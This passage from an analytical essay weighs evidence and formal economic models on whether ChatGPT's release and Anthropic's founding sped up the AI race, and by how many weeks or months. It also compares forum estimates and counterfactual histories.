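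April 2024 is more than sixteen months after ChatGPT's launch, but the spending could have taken that long to have an effect. Nvidia's sales jumped in mid-2023, and companies then had to install the chips, train models on them and test the results, so the first benefits would have appeared in about 2024.

The list of training runs doesn't support the simplest version of this explanation. No model that Epoch lists for 2024 used more compute than Gemini Ultra had in December 2023. Much larger runs appeared only in February 2025, with Grok 3 and GPT-4.5. The index had already sped up by then, and it kept rising at about the same pace afterward. If money caused the change in 2024, it probably did so by paying for more researchers and experiments, for which there is no comparable series.

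The other candidate is a new kind of model, the reasoning model, which learns through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many steps before answering. OpenAI previewed the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, five months after Epoch's estimated break. Such estimates can easily be off by several months, so the dates don't rule out reasoning models.

DeepSeek's R1, which roughly matched o1 four months later, suggests that the method was cheap. Taboga cites a peer-reviewed figure of about $294,000 for the computing cost of R1's reinforcement-learning stage, on top of an estimated $5.6 million for the underlying model. These sums leave out earlier research, and much of the evidence for R1's low cost came from DeepSeek itself. Epoch's estimates imply that R1 needed about one-ninetieth as much compute as Grok 3.

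A company without a huge budget could therefore copy reasoning models quickly, but that doesn't show that such a company could have invented them. OpenAI made the discovery after two years of rapid hiring and investment, and its researchers may have needed both. There is no record of what OpenAI would have tried on a smaller budget, so the index can't show whether the discovery was a delayed effect of ChatGPT or would have happened around the same time anyway. The index also doesn't support the claim that the launch sped up capabilities straight away.

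### What else changed at about the same time

The release of GPT-4 is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. OpenAI released this much better model fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. Nvidia's leap in sales began about five months after ChatGPT and less than two after GPT-4, so either could have persuaded customers to buy more. Epoch's work on capital spending starts its trend at GPT-4's release. Annual data are too coarse to separate the effects of the two launches.

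During 2022 the Federal Reserve also raised its main interest rate from near zero to over 4%, and the Nasdaq index lost about a third of its value. Technology companies then froze hiring and trimmed budgets. Part of the rise in spending since then may be an ordinary recovery, in which case crediting the whole rise to the launch would overstate its effect. But if budgets would have stayed tight without the launch, comparing actual spending with its earlier trend would understate the effect.

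Large US companies had the cash to expand before ChatGPT launched. S&P Global (2026) reports that the cash held by companies in the S&P 500 index reached 3.3 times their capital spending in 2021, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom. They have since drawn down these reserves, partly to pay for AI infrastructure. Without the reserves, ChatGPT's popularity might have led to fewer new data centres.

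Chip supply is the last large confounder. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's launch, and was shipping it by autumn. Cloud companies would have bought many H100s even without ChatGPT, to replace older chips. Shortages also delayed deliveries, so the date of a jump in sales partly reflects when factories could fill orders.

These events all happened within about a year, so a break in spending would look the same if GPT-4 or Nvidia's new chip, rather than ChatGPT, had been mainly responsible. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) calls the cloud companies' spending partly defensive, because a company that doesn't invest may lose customers and AI partners. Defensive spending is racing behaviour, but it doesn't show which event made the companies afraid.

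A cleaner break in the data also wouldn't settle whether the race was coming anyway. If OpenAI had waited to launch its chat assistant with GPT-4, Nvidia's sales might have jumped in the autumn of 2023 instead of the early summer. That would have lowered its 2023 sales but left its 2025 sales almost unchanged. Both sides expect growth to speed up, but they disagree about whether this would have happened a few months later without ChatGPT or after a much longer delay, which nobody can observe.

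### Why Anthropic leaves no mark of its own

A before-and-after comparison is hard to make for Anthropic because there is no good date to use. The company was founded about two years before it launched its first product, Claude, on 14 March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same day, so either launch could have caused any change in share prices or orders that week, and GPT-4's was far more famous.

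Anthropic has also never held the record for training compute on Epoch's list. Claude 3 Opus used an estimated 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2024, less than GPT-4 had a year earlier, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about a tenth as much as Grok 3, released the same month. If the company sped up the growth of compute, it did so by leading other labs to train larger models.

Anthropic's spending is equally hard to find. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how Amazon invests in Anthropic, which spends money on Amazon's chips and cloud services. The data centres that train Claude therefore appear in Amazon's capital spending, and Anthropic's payments appear in Amazon's revenue. Google is also both an investor and a cloud supplier. Subtracting Anthropic's payments from these accounts would not show what spending would have been without the company, because Amazon might have built the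 same data centres for another customer.

If rumours about Claude brought ChatGPT's launch forward, Anthropic was also responsible for some of the 2023 rise in chip sales and start-up funding, but annual totals cannot separate its contribution from OpenAI's.

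## What formal models say about adding a competitor

Anthropic's effect on the race is hard to find in companies' financial reports because its money and chips show up in other companies' accounts. Formal models avoid this problem because the economist assumes what each lab wants, works out what they would all do as a result, and then repeats the calculation with one more lab.

Most of these models share the same basic reasoning. By working faster or testing less, a lab can reach a valuable milestone sooner, which brings its rewards forward and makes it more likely to beat its rivals. The extra speed also makes a catastrophe slightly more likely. A catastrophe would hurt every lab and the public, but each lab weighs only its own loss, so it goes faster than the labs would choose together. Adding another lab gives each one more rival to beat, and may also shrink the share of the total danger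 that each lab takes into account.

This reasoning assumes a real reward for coming first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were working at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety. But they accepted that later entrants often do better than pioneers, because they can use the pioneer's research and know more about the market. Anthropic launched its chatbot after OpenAI, and by late 2026 it had the higher annualised revenue. Whether labs race depends on the reward they expect, though, and in 2023 Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch.

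### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

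A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, at e = 0.4 a rival's success lowers its payoff 40% as much as a disaster would, and at e = 1 the two are equally bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests that firms might prefer a rival's success to a disaster because the first mover's advantage may be modest or because a disaster may threaten the wider economy.

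Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. At equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice alone, these two effects balance:

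se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

(If the result is above 1, teams choose complete safety.) A third team makes each team less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose carelessness causes the disaster, but each team still gains as much by cutting safety. Each team therefore takes more risk.

The number of teams and their enmity affect how careful the teams are only through the product of the two, so three teams with an enmity of two-thirds are exactly as careful as two teams with an enmity of 1.

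Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this example, a disaster is more likely when teams know more. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the best team cuts safety until the second-best no longer finds it worthwhile to compete, so the leader is careless when a rival is close behind.

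Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk of disaster. It can lower it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

In the model, teams choose once how careful to be, and then one of them wins. The model covers how much care labs take before release, but it has no dates, so it can't show whether an extra lab makes a capability arrive sooner.

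### Why two rivals might be the worst number

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached almost the opposite result about the number of developers. In the model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any developer loosens them past an unknown critical level, a catastrophe hits everyone. Otherwise the developers compete for a prize, and those with stronger technology are more likely to win.

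A developer with no rivals would be fairly careful. Adding a second developer creates the danger, because each can then improve its odds of winning by loosening its restrictions. Adding more developers after that reduces the danger. The gain from slightly looser restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers, a fraction that falls from 0.25 for two developers to 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. With more developers, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe is just as fatal to each of them.

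In Polborn's example, developers value the prize at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. If the contest heavily favours the strongest developer, his formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two developers, 39% with three and 32% with five. The result holds only if no developer values the prize more than it fears a catastrophe. It also describes only the safest equilibrium. There is always another in which no developer restricts anything, because caution achieves nothing when a rival is completely reckless.

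The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice* only the winner can, so a team with many rivals can cut safety knowing that it will probably lose. In Polborn's model any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. His assumption seems closer to frontier AI today, since several labs have models of similar ability and any of those models could fail.

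OpenAI and Alphabet were both training frontier models before Anthropic existed, so Polborn's model implies that a third lab would have made the race slightly less reckless. But it also implies that a newcomer's good intentions matter little, because in any equilibrium all developers choose the same restrictions, which depend on the most reckless developer's preferences. A developer that is stricter than the loosest one lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to pause only if it had a significant lead fits this prediction fairly well.

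### Gan's model of the final stretch

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds calendar time by modeling a race over a future "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, the split is 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. A lab can change only its capability research share, with any increase taken from the customers' share, and it keeps the same split for the whole period.

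Cutting research slows a lab less than one might expect. With Gan's numbers, the length of the takeoff in months for a research share of x% is:

T(x) = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/x))

If a lab cuts its share from 50% to 25%, the takeoff lengthens only from 18 to 22.1 months. One reason is diminishing returns, since a lab needs four times the research computing power to go twice as fast. The other is that a lab's total computing power doubles every six months, so a lab that takes longer has more to work with later.

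The danger in each month depends on how capable the models are and how quickly they are improving. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both kinds of danger. A slower lab therefore reaches each dangerous level better prepared, but also spends longer there. Gan adds up the monthly danger into a cumulative hazard and asks how much an extra month must reduce it before a lab will accept the delay. For a racing lab the threshold is:

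Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later rewards, κ is how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.

The threshold contains Nr instead of r because each lab's own models account for only one Nth of the industry's danger, so each lab ignores the rest of the benefit of its delay. The second term represents the contest for the prize. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of two equally advanced rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with one in three if all three were level.

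With three labs, the threshold is 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest. If a common rule set the same research share for every lab to maximise their combined payoff, the threshold would be only 0.25% a month, because one of them gets the prize however fast they go.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
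|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The three-lab row is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three labs would race at that speed. The other rows show what the same equations imply when one thing changes. If the market rewarded a lead half as much, for instance, three labs would take 29.4 months, about as long as two labs take in the table, so halving the reward slows the race about as much as removing the third lab.

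The 69-month figure also depends heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance were 25%, the common rule would allow 0.72% research, which gives a takeoff of about 48 months by the formula above. If it were below about 12%, no value of κ would reproduce the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that his figure should be higher than theirs because he assumes a fast takeoff.

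### A third lab and a fourth

Gan assumes in the table that the industry's total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. Adding a lab therefore gives each one a smaller share of that danger, so each takes less of it into account. The threshold rises from 5.0% a month with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four.

Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each lab's models add a fixed amount of danger. Each lab then takes the same amount of its own danger into account however many rivals it has. Competition also weakens when there are many labs, because each has little chance of winning and a head start adds little to its expected earnings. His formula gives thresholds of 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five.

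A third lab therefore makes the others race harder under both assumptions, but a fourth does so only under the first. The second assumption looks more realistic for labs that train separate models, each of which could go wrong on its own. Even under that assumption, total risk rises with each added lab, up to the five that Gan tested, because the number of dangerous models grows.

### Restraint and what rivals can see

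If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs too, but only from 50% to 35%. By the formula, they finish in about 20 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. This share is only slightly larger for milder restraint. If one lab cuts its research to 10%, it achieves 30% of the reduction that a common rule at that level would.

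In 2022, Anthropic held back the release of Claude but not its research, and OpenAI couldn't see that decision. The models are more informative about commitments that rivals can observe. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an account of three economists' model, reports that if one company convincingly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down, and all of them may be better off.

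*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies what makes such restraint last. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at its own steady pace. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is high, keeping pace with safety knowledge is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

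They then suppose that a firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices, and a longer delay allows a bigger lead. In the middle range of danger, firms continue to hold back only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside each lab could shorten it, the arrangement Anthropic offered in September 2026. Their model has only two firms, so it can't show what adding a third would do, but each firm would presumably have another rival to monitor.

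This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that ignorance was safest. But in their model, teams choose once and can't react to each other's choices, so a team that learns of a close rival can only respond by taking more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose repeatedly, and a firm that can see its rival can punish it for breaking an understanding. Labs watch one another for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model probably fits them better.

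Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. He adds that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. Even so, his result complicates the case for Anthropic's policy of generally not publishing its capabilities research. The policy avoids helping rivals catch up, but in a model like his, secrecy also makes a lead worth racing for.

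### New resources or divided ones

A new competitor can bring new money, chips and people into the industry, or take them from existing labs. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), the paper behind the Chicago article, examines the second case. In its model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so the industry moves faster and the risk rises.

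They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it makes the result safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many.

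In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power. He doesn't test dividing a fixed stock among more labs, but his equations can be applied to that case. If a third lab took an equal share of two labs' chips, each lab would have two-thirds of what the first two had. Each would then raise the share it uses for research from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers, and still finish in 18 months. Labs can do this easily in the model because it ignores revenue from customers. If they needed that revenue and kept research at 50%, they would take a little over 20 months, still much less than the 27.7 months two labs take.

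Both models therefore suggest that a third lab speeds up progress even if it brings nothing new. A reasonable objection is that if progress depends mainly on the largest single training run, splitting the chips among more labs makes that run smaller. Three labs may also spend much of their computing power discovering the same things. Neither model accounts for these drawbacks of dividing computing power among more labs.

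Anthropic both divided existing resources and added new ones, and the mix changed over time. Its first fourteen or so people came from OpenAI, so in 2021 it mostly divided a small pool of expertise, and OpenAI may have slowed for a while as a result. The $580 million it announced in April 2022 was partly new money for the field, though some of its investors might otherwise have backed another AI company. During the 2023 chip shortage, much of the computing power Anthropic used must have been unavailable to others.

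Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic looks more like an addition to frontier labs' total funding, because Amazon had no leading model of its own and OpenAI's main partner was Microsoft. Over several years, such spending also leads chipmakers to produce more. So Anthropic probably mostly divided existing resources until about 2023 and has mostly added to them since.

### Applying the models to 2021–2023

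These results describe a later and more dangerous stage than the one in which Anthropic was founded. Gan's race starts when AI can automate the engineering that produces it, and no model of 2021 came close to that. Those models also posed little risk of catastrophe, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms would have raced at that level of danger even without a third. If so, Anthropic's entry can't have ended a truce that would otherwise have held.

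But the history fits that prediction badly, because Google held its chatbot back for more than two years. The models leave out Google's concerns about reputation and advertising. They also assume that every lab knows how valuable the prize is. Most labs learned this only after ChatGPT's launch.

The models also usually treat labs as equals, but in those that don't, a lab's position matters a great deal. When all capabilities are public in *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's care depends only on its lead over the second-best team, so a distant third has no effect. Anthropic was behind on released models until Claude 3 in March 2024, so on that view it put little pressure on the leader before then. But a lab can seem closer than its products suggest, as Anthropic did in the rumour that reportedly alarmed OpenAI in November 2022.

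Most of the models also leave out the possibility that a new lab changes its rivals' norms, as Anthropic claims to do. The closest factor in *Racing to the Precipice* is enmity. When nobody knows any team's capability, adding a third team would make a disaster less likely if it lowered everyone's enmity from 1 to below two-thirds. But Anthropic isn't an obvious candidate for lowering enmity, because its founders left another lab whose leaders they distrusted.

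Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a closer case, a government-backed project that puts safety ahead of speed. In their model, such a project can make private competitors more cautious, so a new entrant can improve a race if it really cares less about winning. Anthropic's founders control just over half the votes on ordinary matters, which gives them some freedom to act that way. But unlike a public project, Anthropic has to sell its models to pay for its chips.

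## Estimates of the time gained, and the histories they assume

Formal models show how a third lab could shorten a race, but they can't be used to estimate how many weeks sooner advanced AI will arrive because of ChatGPT's launch or Anthropic's founding. A few people have guessed, mostly in 2023 in comment threads on AI safety forums, and with many caveats. Christiano said he hadn't thought about his figure much, and the commenter with the largest figure called it "just my eyeballing".

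| Who made the guess | Decision | What came sooner | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Advanced AI | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka, 2023 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Advanced AI | 8 to 16 weeks |
| A forum commenter, 2023 | Anthropic exists and competes | Advanced AI | 3 to 5 months |
| Rethink Priorities | OpenAI publishes its papers on GPT-3 and scaling | The scaling laws or a model like GPT-3 | 6 months (range 1 to 18) |
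| Another forum commenter, 2023 | OpenAI bets on scaling up GPT-2 and on RLHF | A chatbot with ChatGPT's abilities | 3 to 7 years |
| Critics of Anthropic | OpenAI exists | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years |

The guesses range from one week to seven years, partly because they concern different decisions and different outcomes. OpenAI had to make several large bets before it had a chatbot to release, and a history without any of those bets would differ from ours far more than one where only the release didn't happen. Also, a chatbot that arrives five years early doesn't necessarily bring advanced AI forward by five years.

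These figures overlap, so they can't be added together. Without OpenAI there would have been no ChatGPT, and Anthropic's founders would not have worked together there. The guess about Anthropic is also mostly the time by which its author thinks Anthropic brought forward the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### Turning ten billion dollars into weeks

Christiano and Habryka are the only people on this list who showed how they got from ChatGPT's release to a date for advanced AI. They started from Habryka's claim that the release led to about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned how large Habryka thought total AI investment was. Habryka put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and new organisations and the rest staying inside companies like Google and Microsoft.

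Habryka guessed that this total could easily vary by half from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products took off. By that estimate, $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation depended on products. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that, which he thought plausible for by far the most successful AI product of recent years.

Ten billion dollars is 2% to 5% of Habryka's total. Christiano said he would probably accept an increase of that size. He guessed that it would bring advanced AI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. After allowing for other effects, he estimated that the release as a whole brought advanced AI one to four weeks closer.

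Christiano gave no formula, but a simple one produces nearly the same answer. Suppose a launch permanently raises investment by a fraction p, investment otherwise grows g-fold a year, and a share s of AI progress comes from growing investment, while the rest comes from ideas that would have arrived anyway. The time gained, in years, is:

s × ln(1 + p) / ln g

If half of progress depends on investment and investment doubles every year, a 2% to 5% rise in investment moves progress forward by 0.7 to 1.8 weeks. The next table repeats the calculation for a smaller total and for slower growth. The slower rate, 35% a year, is roughly how fast the capital spending of the four largest technology companies grew from 2022 to 2025.

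| Total AI investment in 2023 | $10 billion as a share | Time gained if investment doubles each year | Time gained if it grows 35% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 2% | 0.7 weeks | 1.7 weeks |
| $200 billion | 5% | 1.8 weeks | 4.2 weeks |
| $50 billion | 20% | 6.9 weeks | 16 weeks |

The time gained is greater when spending grows more slowly, because the industry would have taken longer to reach the higher level by itself. So the same $10 billion can speed up the industry by less than a week or by nearly four months.

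The $50 billion total comes from another commenter, who thought Habryka's figures were inflated. If four big companies each invested $50 billion and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar of pay, each could hire about 55,000 people at an average salary of $300,000. The companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people each, so the commenter guessed $50 billion for all of them together. The commenter admitted that the equipment ratio might be too low, and the companies' later spending on chips suggests it was. But in 2023 much of their capital spending still went to warehouses and ordinary servers, so $50 billion may have been closer than $200 billion for AI alone.

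But a smaller total wouldn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT accounted for a larger share of investment. Habryka justified the $10 billion as a share of the variation in investment, and that variation would shrink with the total. If the total was $50 billion, products would explain about $12.5 billion of variation, and 8% to 20% of that is $1 billion to $2.5 billion. ChatGPT's share of all investment would again be 2% to 5%. The bottom row of the table therefore needs a separate justification for the $10 billion.

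There isn't a very good estimate of ChatGPT's effect on investment. Christiano doubted that its reception had raised even OpenAI's valuation by as much as Habryka estimated, and thought other products, including GPT-4 and DALL-E, accounted for much of the increase. Microsoft's $10 billion investment was under discussion before the launch. Habryka also counted Google's and Microsoft's responses within their own budgets, which nobody could observe.

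Habryka reached 8 to 16 weeks by arguing that these dollars were unusually harmful. He thought a good part of the money would go directly towards artificial general intelligence, whereas most AI investment pays for applications, so he multiplied its effect by three to five, which turns Christiano's one or two weeks into three to ten. He then added a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, without giving numbers. A 10% chance that it sped up the race by a full year, for example, would add about five weeks, enough to reach his range.

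So Habryka's figure is an average that includes an unlikely disaster, and by his own reasoning the most likely gain is smaller. For the multiplier, he had previously guessed that a dollar spent on applications speeds up advanced AI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on research towards it, and he described his uncertainty about that number as huge.

### Money brought forward

Christiano's preferred question, how much money ChatGPT had brought forward and by how long, can also be turned into weeks.

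Suppose investors were holding back a fifth of AI investment until they had proof that the public wanted chatbots, and that ChatGPT provided it three and a half months before an assistant launched with GPT-4 would have. If investment doubles every year and half of progress depends on it, as assumed earlier, ChatGPT's launch brought progress forward by about a week and a half. If investors had been holding back all investment, the gain would be about seven and a half weeks.

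If the launch only moved money forward by fifteen weeks, it can't have brought advanced AI forward by more than fifteen weeks, even if progress depended only on money. Habryka's upper figure is slightly more than that. To defend it, he would need to show that GPT-4 would not have had the same effect in March 2023, or that ChatGPT permanently changed how fast companies were willing to go. The small chance he gives to a huge effect on the race is a guess about the second possibility.

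### From an earlier product to earlier advanced AI

The commenter who put Anthropic's effect at three to five months was replying to *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* by Karnofsky (2023), a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky argued that a careful lab could do a lot of good while speeding up AI only slightly. It could avoid releasing anything more advanced than other labs had already released, and he thought it could still make big profits. He disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

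The commenter replied that one more lab made a bigger difference than that, because few labs were close to the frontier. In the commenter's view, only OpenAI and Anthropic had products at that level in mid-2023, because Google had not been a serious player for the previous seven months. They argued that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have waited longer before improving on ChatGPT, and then before adding features such as plugins to GPT-4. The commenter guessed that Anthropic had led to two significant features that would not otherwise have appeared and had shortened timelines by three to five months.

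The commenter attributed most of those months to OpenAI releasing both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic. The reported rumours about Claude support this claim for ChatGPT. The commenter offered no evidence for GPT-4, which OpenAI spent six months making safer after training it.

Karnofsky objected that it was "a big leap" to infer from an earlier product that advanced AI would arrive earlier by the same amount. The commenter replied that the product's date gave only a minimum for the speedup, because an earlier release attracts money and talent earlier and AI then helps to build better AI. But this compounding increases a lead in capability without lengthening the lead in time. A three-month head start remains three months unless it changes the industry's pace, for example by making labs permanently more afraid of one another.

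Karnofsky similarly argued that all the events the commenter named would almost certainly have happened before advanced AI arrived anyway. Research would have continued during the months without ChatGPT, and he thought the companies already active had enough money to work at nearly full speed until GPT-4. Newcomers attracted by ChatGPT could not have contributed much in so short a time.

Karnofsky described two ways excitement might turn into investment. If investors only needed time to react, every month without ChatGPT would have delayed the rush by a month. If they were reacting to how good the best public model was, they would have invested just as much once GPT-4 came out, whether or not ChatGPT had come first. He guessed that the truth was somewhere in between. In that case, the absence of ChatGPT would have delayed investment by less than three and a half months, and advanced AI by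 less than that.

He had been more worried in mid-2022, when the acceleration the commenter described was still avoidable. By 2023 ChatGPT was out, and he thought another competitor could do much less additional harm.

### How to judge an alternative history

All these guesses compare the real world with an imagined one. An imagined history that changes one small thing is the easiest to check and deserves the most trust, because everything before the change stays as it was and the consequences can be traced a few steps at a time. Larger changes require the writer to invent more events.

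The imagined change should also have a cause that was possible at the time, and preferably the people involved discussed the alternative. Hardly anybody in November 2022 expected ChatGPT to attract so many users, so it is less credible that Altman would have held it back because he foresaw a race with Google than because preparing for GPT-4 had exhausted his staff.

Finally, the new history has to agree with the other facts. A writer who removes OpenAI also has to remove the papers it published, and can't assume either that its researchers would have done the same work somewhere else or that they would have done nothing.

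### A world without ChatGPT in 2022

This history requires only one very small change to what is known about 2022, that Altman doesn't order a chatbot in mid-November. OpenAI officials had already considered launching an assistant alongside GPT-4 instead. Because so little has to change, people can say more about this history than about the others.

If OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT when it did, the first popular chatbot would most likely have arrived with GPT-4, about three and a half months later. Less likely histories with longer delays raise the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 75% chance of a launch with GPT-4, a 20% chance that the public had to wait nine months for a rival's chatbot, and a 5% chance that no company launched one for two years. The average delay is then 5.6 months (0.75 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.05 × 24). Two people can therefore agree about the most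 likely history and still estimate different average delays, as Christiano and Habryka perhaps did.

One commenter thought Google and others were only about six months from releasing something themselves, which is close to Pichai's later claim of "a few months". The same commenter worried that slower releases would have alarmed people less. Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 followed ChatGPT so quickly that many people realised how fast AI was moving, but with longer gaps they might have got used to each release.

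A gentler sequence seems unlikely if OpenAI had still released GPT-4 in March. The public would then have first met chatbots through a much stronger model, and Christiano's argument about the gap between ability and reputation suggests a bigger shock. OpenAI would have had to delay GPT-4 as well, which is a larger change to history.

With a delay, politicians would also have noticed AI some months later. Karnofsky counted this as a partial drawback of waiting, because he thought regulation might depend more than research does on how much time has passed since the public became excited. If governments take two years to write rules after a shock, an earlier shock leads to earlier rules.

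### A world without Anthropic

Anthropic's founders discussed staying at OpenAI to keep fighting for better safety practices. But a history without Anthropic departs from the real one about two years earlier than a history without ChatGPT's launch, so the differences had more time to accumulate.

Karnofsky later gave a reason to think that Anthropic's absence would slow its rivals very little. By July 2025 he was working for Anthropic, and he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that some competitors would be delighted if the company announced it was slowing down, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily recruit people who wanted to work at the frontier. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion. He was also describing a company that withdraws after four years, which would leave rivals better off than if it had never existed, because they could benefit from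 the staff it had trained and the research it had published.

The forum post *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argues that Amodei's work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic probably shortened timelines significantly, but that the company now shortens them only a little. One reason given is that Anthropic reveals few of its ideas. The author knew of no important leaks from it about reasoning models until OpenAI and DeepSeek had already shown how they worked. The post suggests that Anthropic still puts pressure mainly on OpenAI, which may test its products less because it has only two or three real competitors.

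Events in 2026 make it harder to believe that the present effect is small. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies that set the pace for everyone else. According to the essay, OpenAI led mostly unchallenged for three years and spent that time on plans ranging from video to wearable devices and a social network, while Anthropic's Claude Code came to define coding agents. Those agents now speed up AI research.

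If that is right, a world without Anthropic might have had good coding agents later, because OpenAI would have had less reason to focus on them. The delay might have been short, since by the same account OpenAI was never far behind and closed much of the gap within months. The essay also suggests that Chinese labs follow American models closely enough that progress in China might slow if OpenAI and Anthropic did.

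Second Thoughts wrote this in spring 2026, when Google seemed unable to keep up. Google has since released a model close to the best, but even if it could have replaced Anthropic by late 2026, it might not have been able to a year earlier.

### A world without OpenAI

Removing OpenAI changes history from 2015 onwards and also removes ChatGPT and Anthropic. The commenter who guessed three to seven years was asking when the world would have had a chatbot like ChatGPT if OpenAI had not scaled GPT-2 into GPT-3 and invested in RLHF. The commenter thought few organisations could have tried either, and fewer would have wanted to, but expected a model as impressive as GPT-4 within three years of the first such chatbot.

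Rethink Priorities' estimate of six months does not necessarily conflict with this, because it addresses a narrower question. It assumes that OpenAI existed and did its research but did not publish the results. By the time OpenAI published them, researchers elsewhere had already seen GPT-2. Irving also brought his memo about scaling from OpenAI to DeepMind, so a history without OpenAI would lack both GPT-2 and the memo.

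However, Google had started on its own chatbot before GPT-3 and could afford to train large models, so a seven-year delay in the technology is hard to defend. A delay of several years in public access is more plausible, since Google kept refusing to release what it had.

In 2023 the same commenter gave Google a 50% chance of releasing a competitor to ChatGPT before 2024 and a 90% chance before 2025, and Google launched Bard that March. But OpenAI had pressured Google to act, so Bard's launch date is weak evidence of how long Google would have waited without that pressure.

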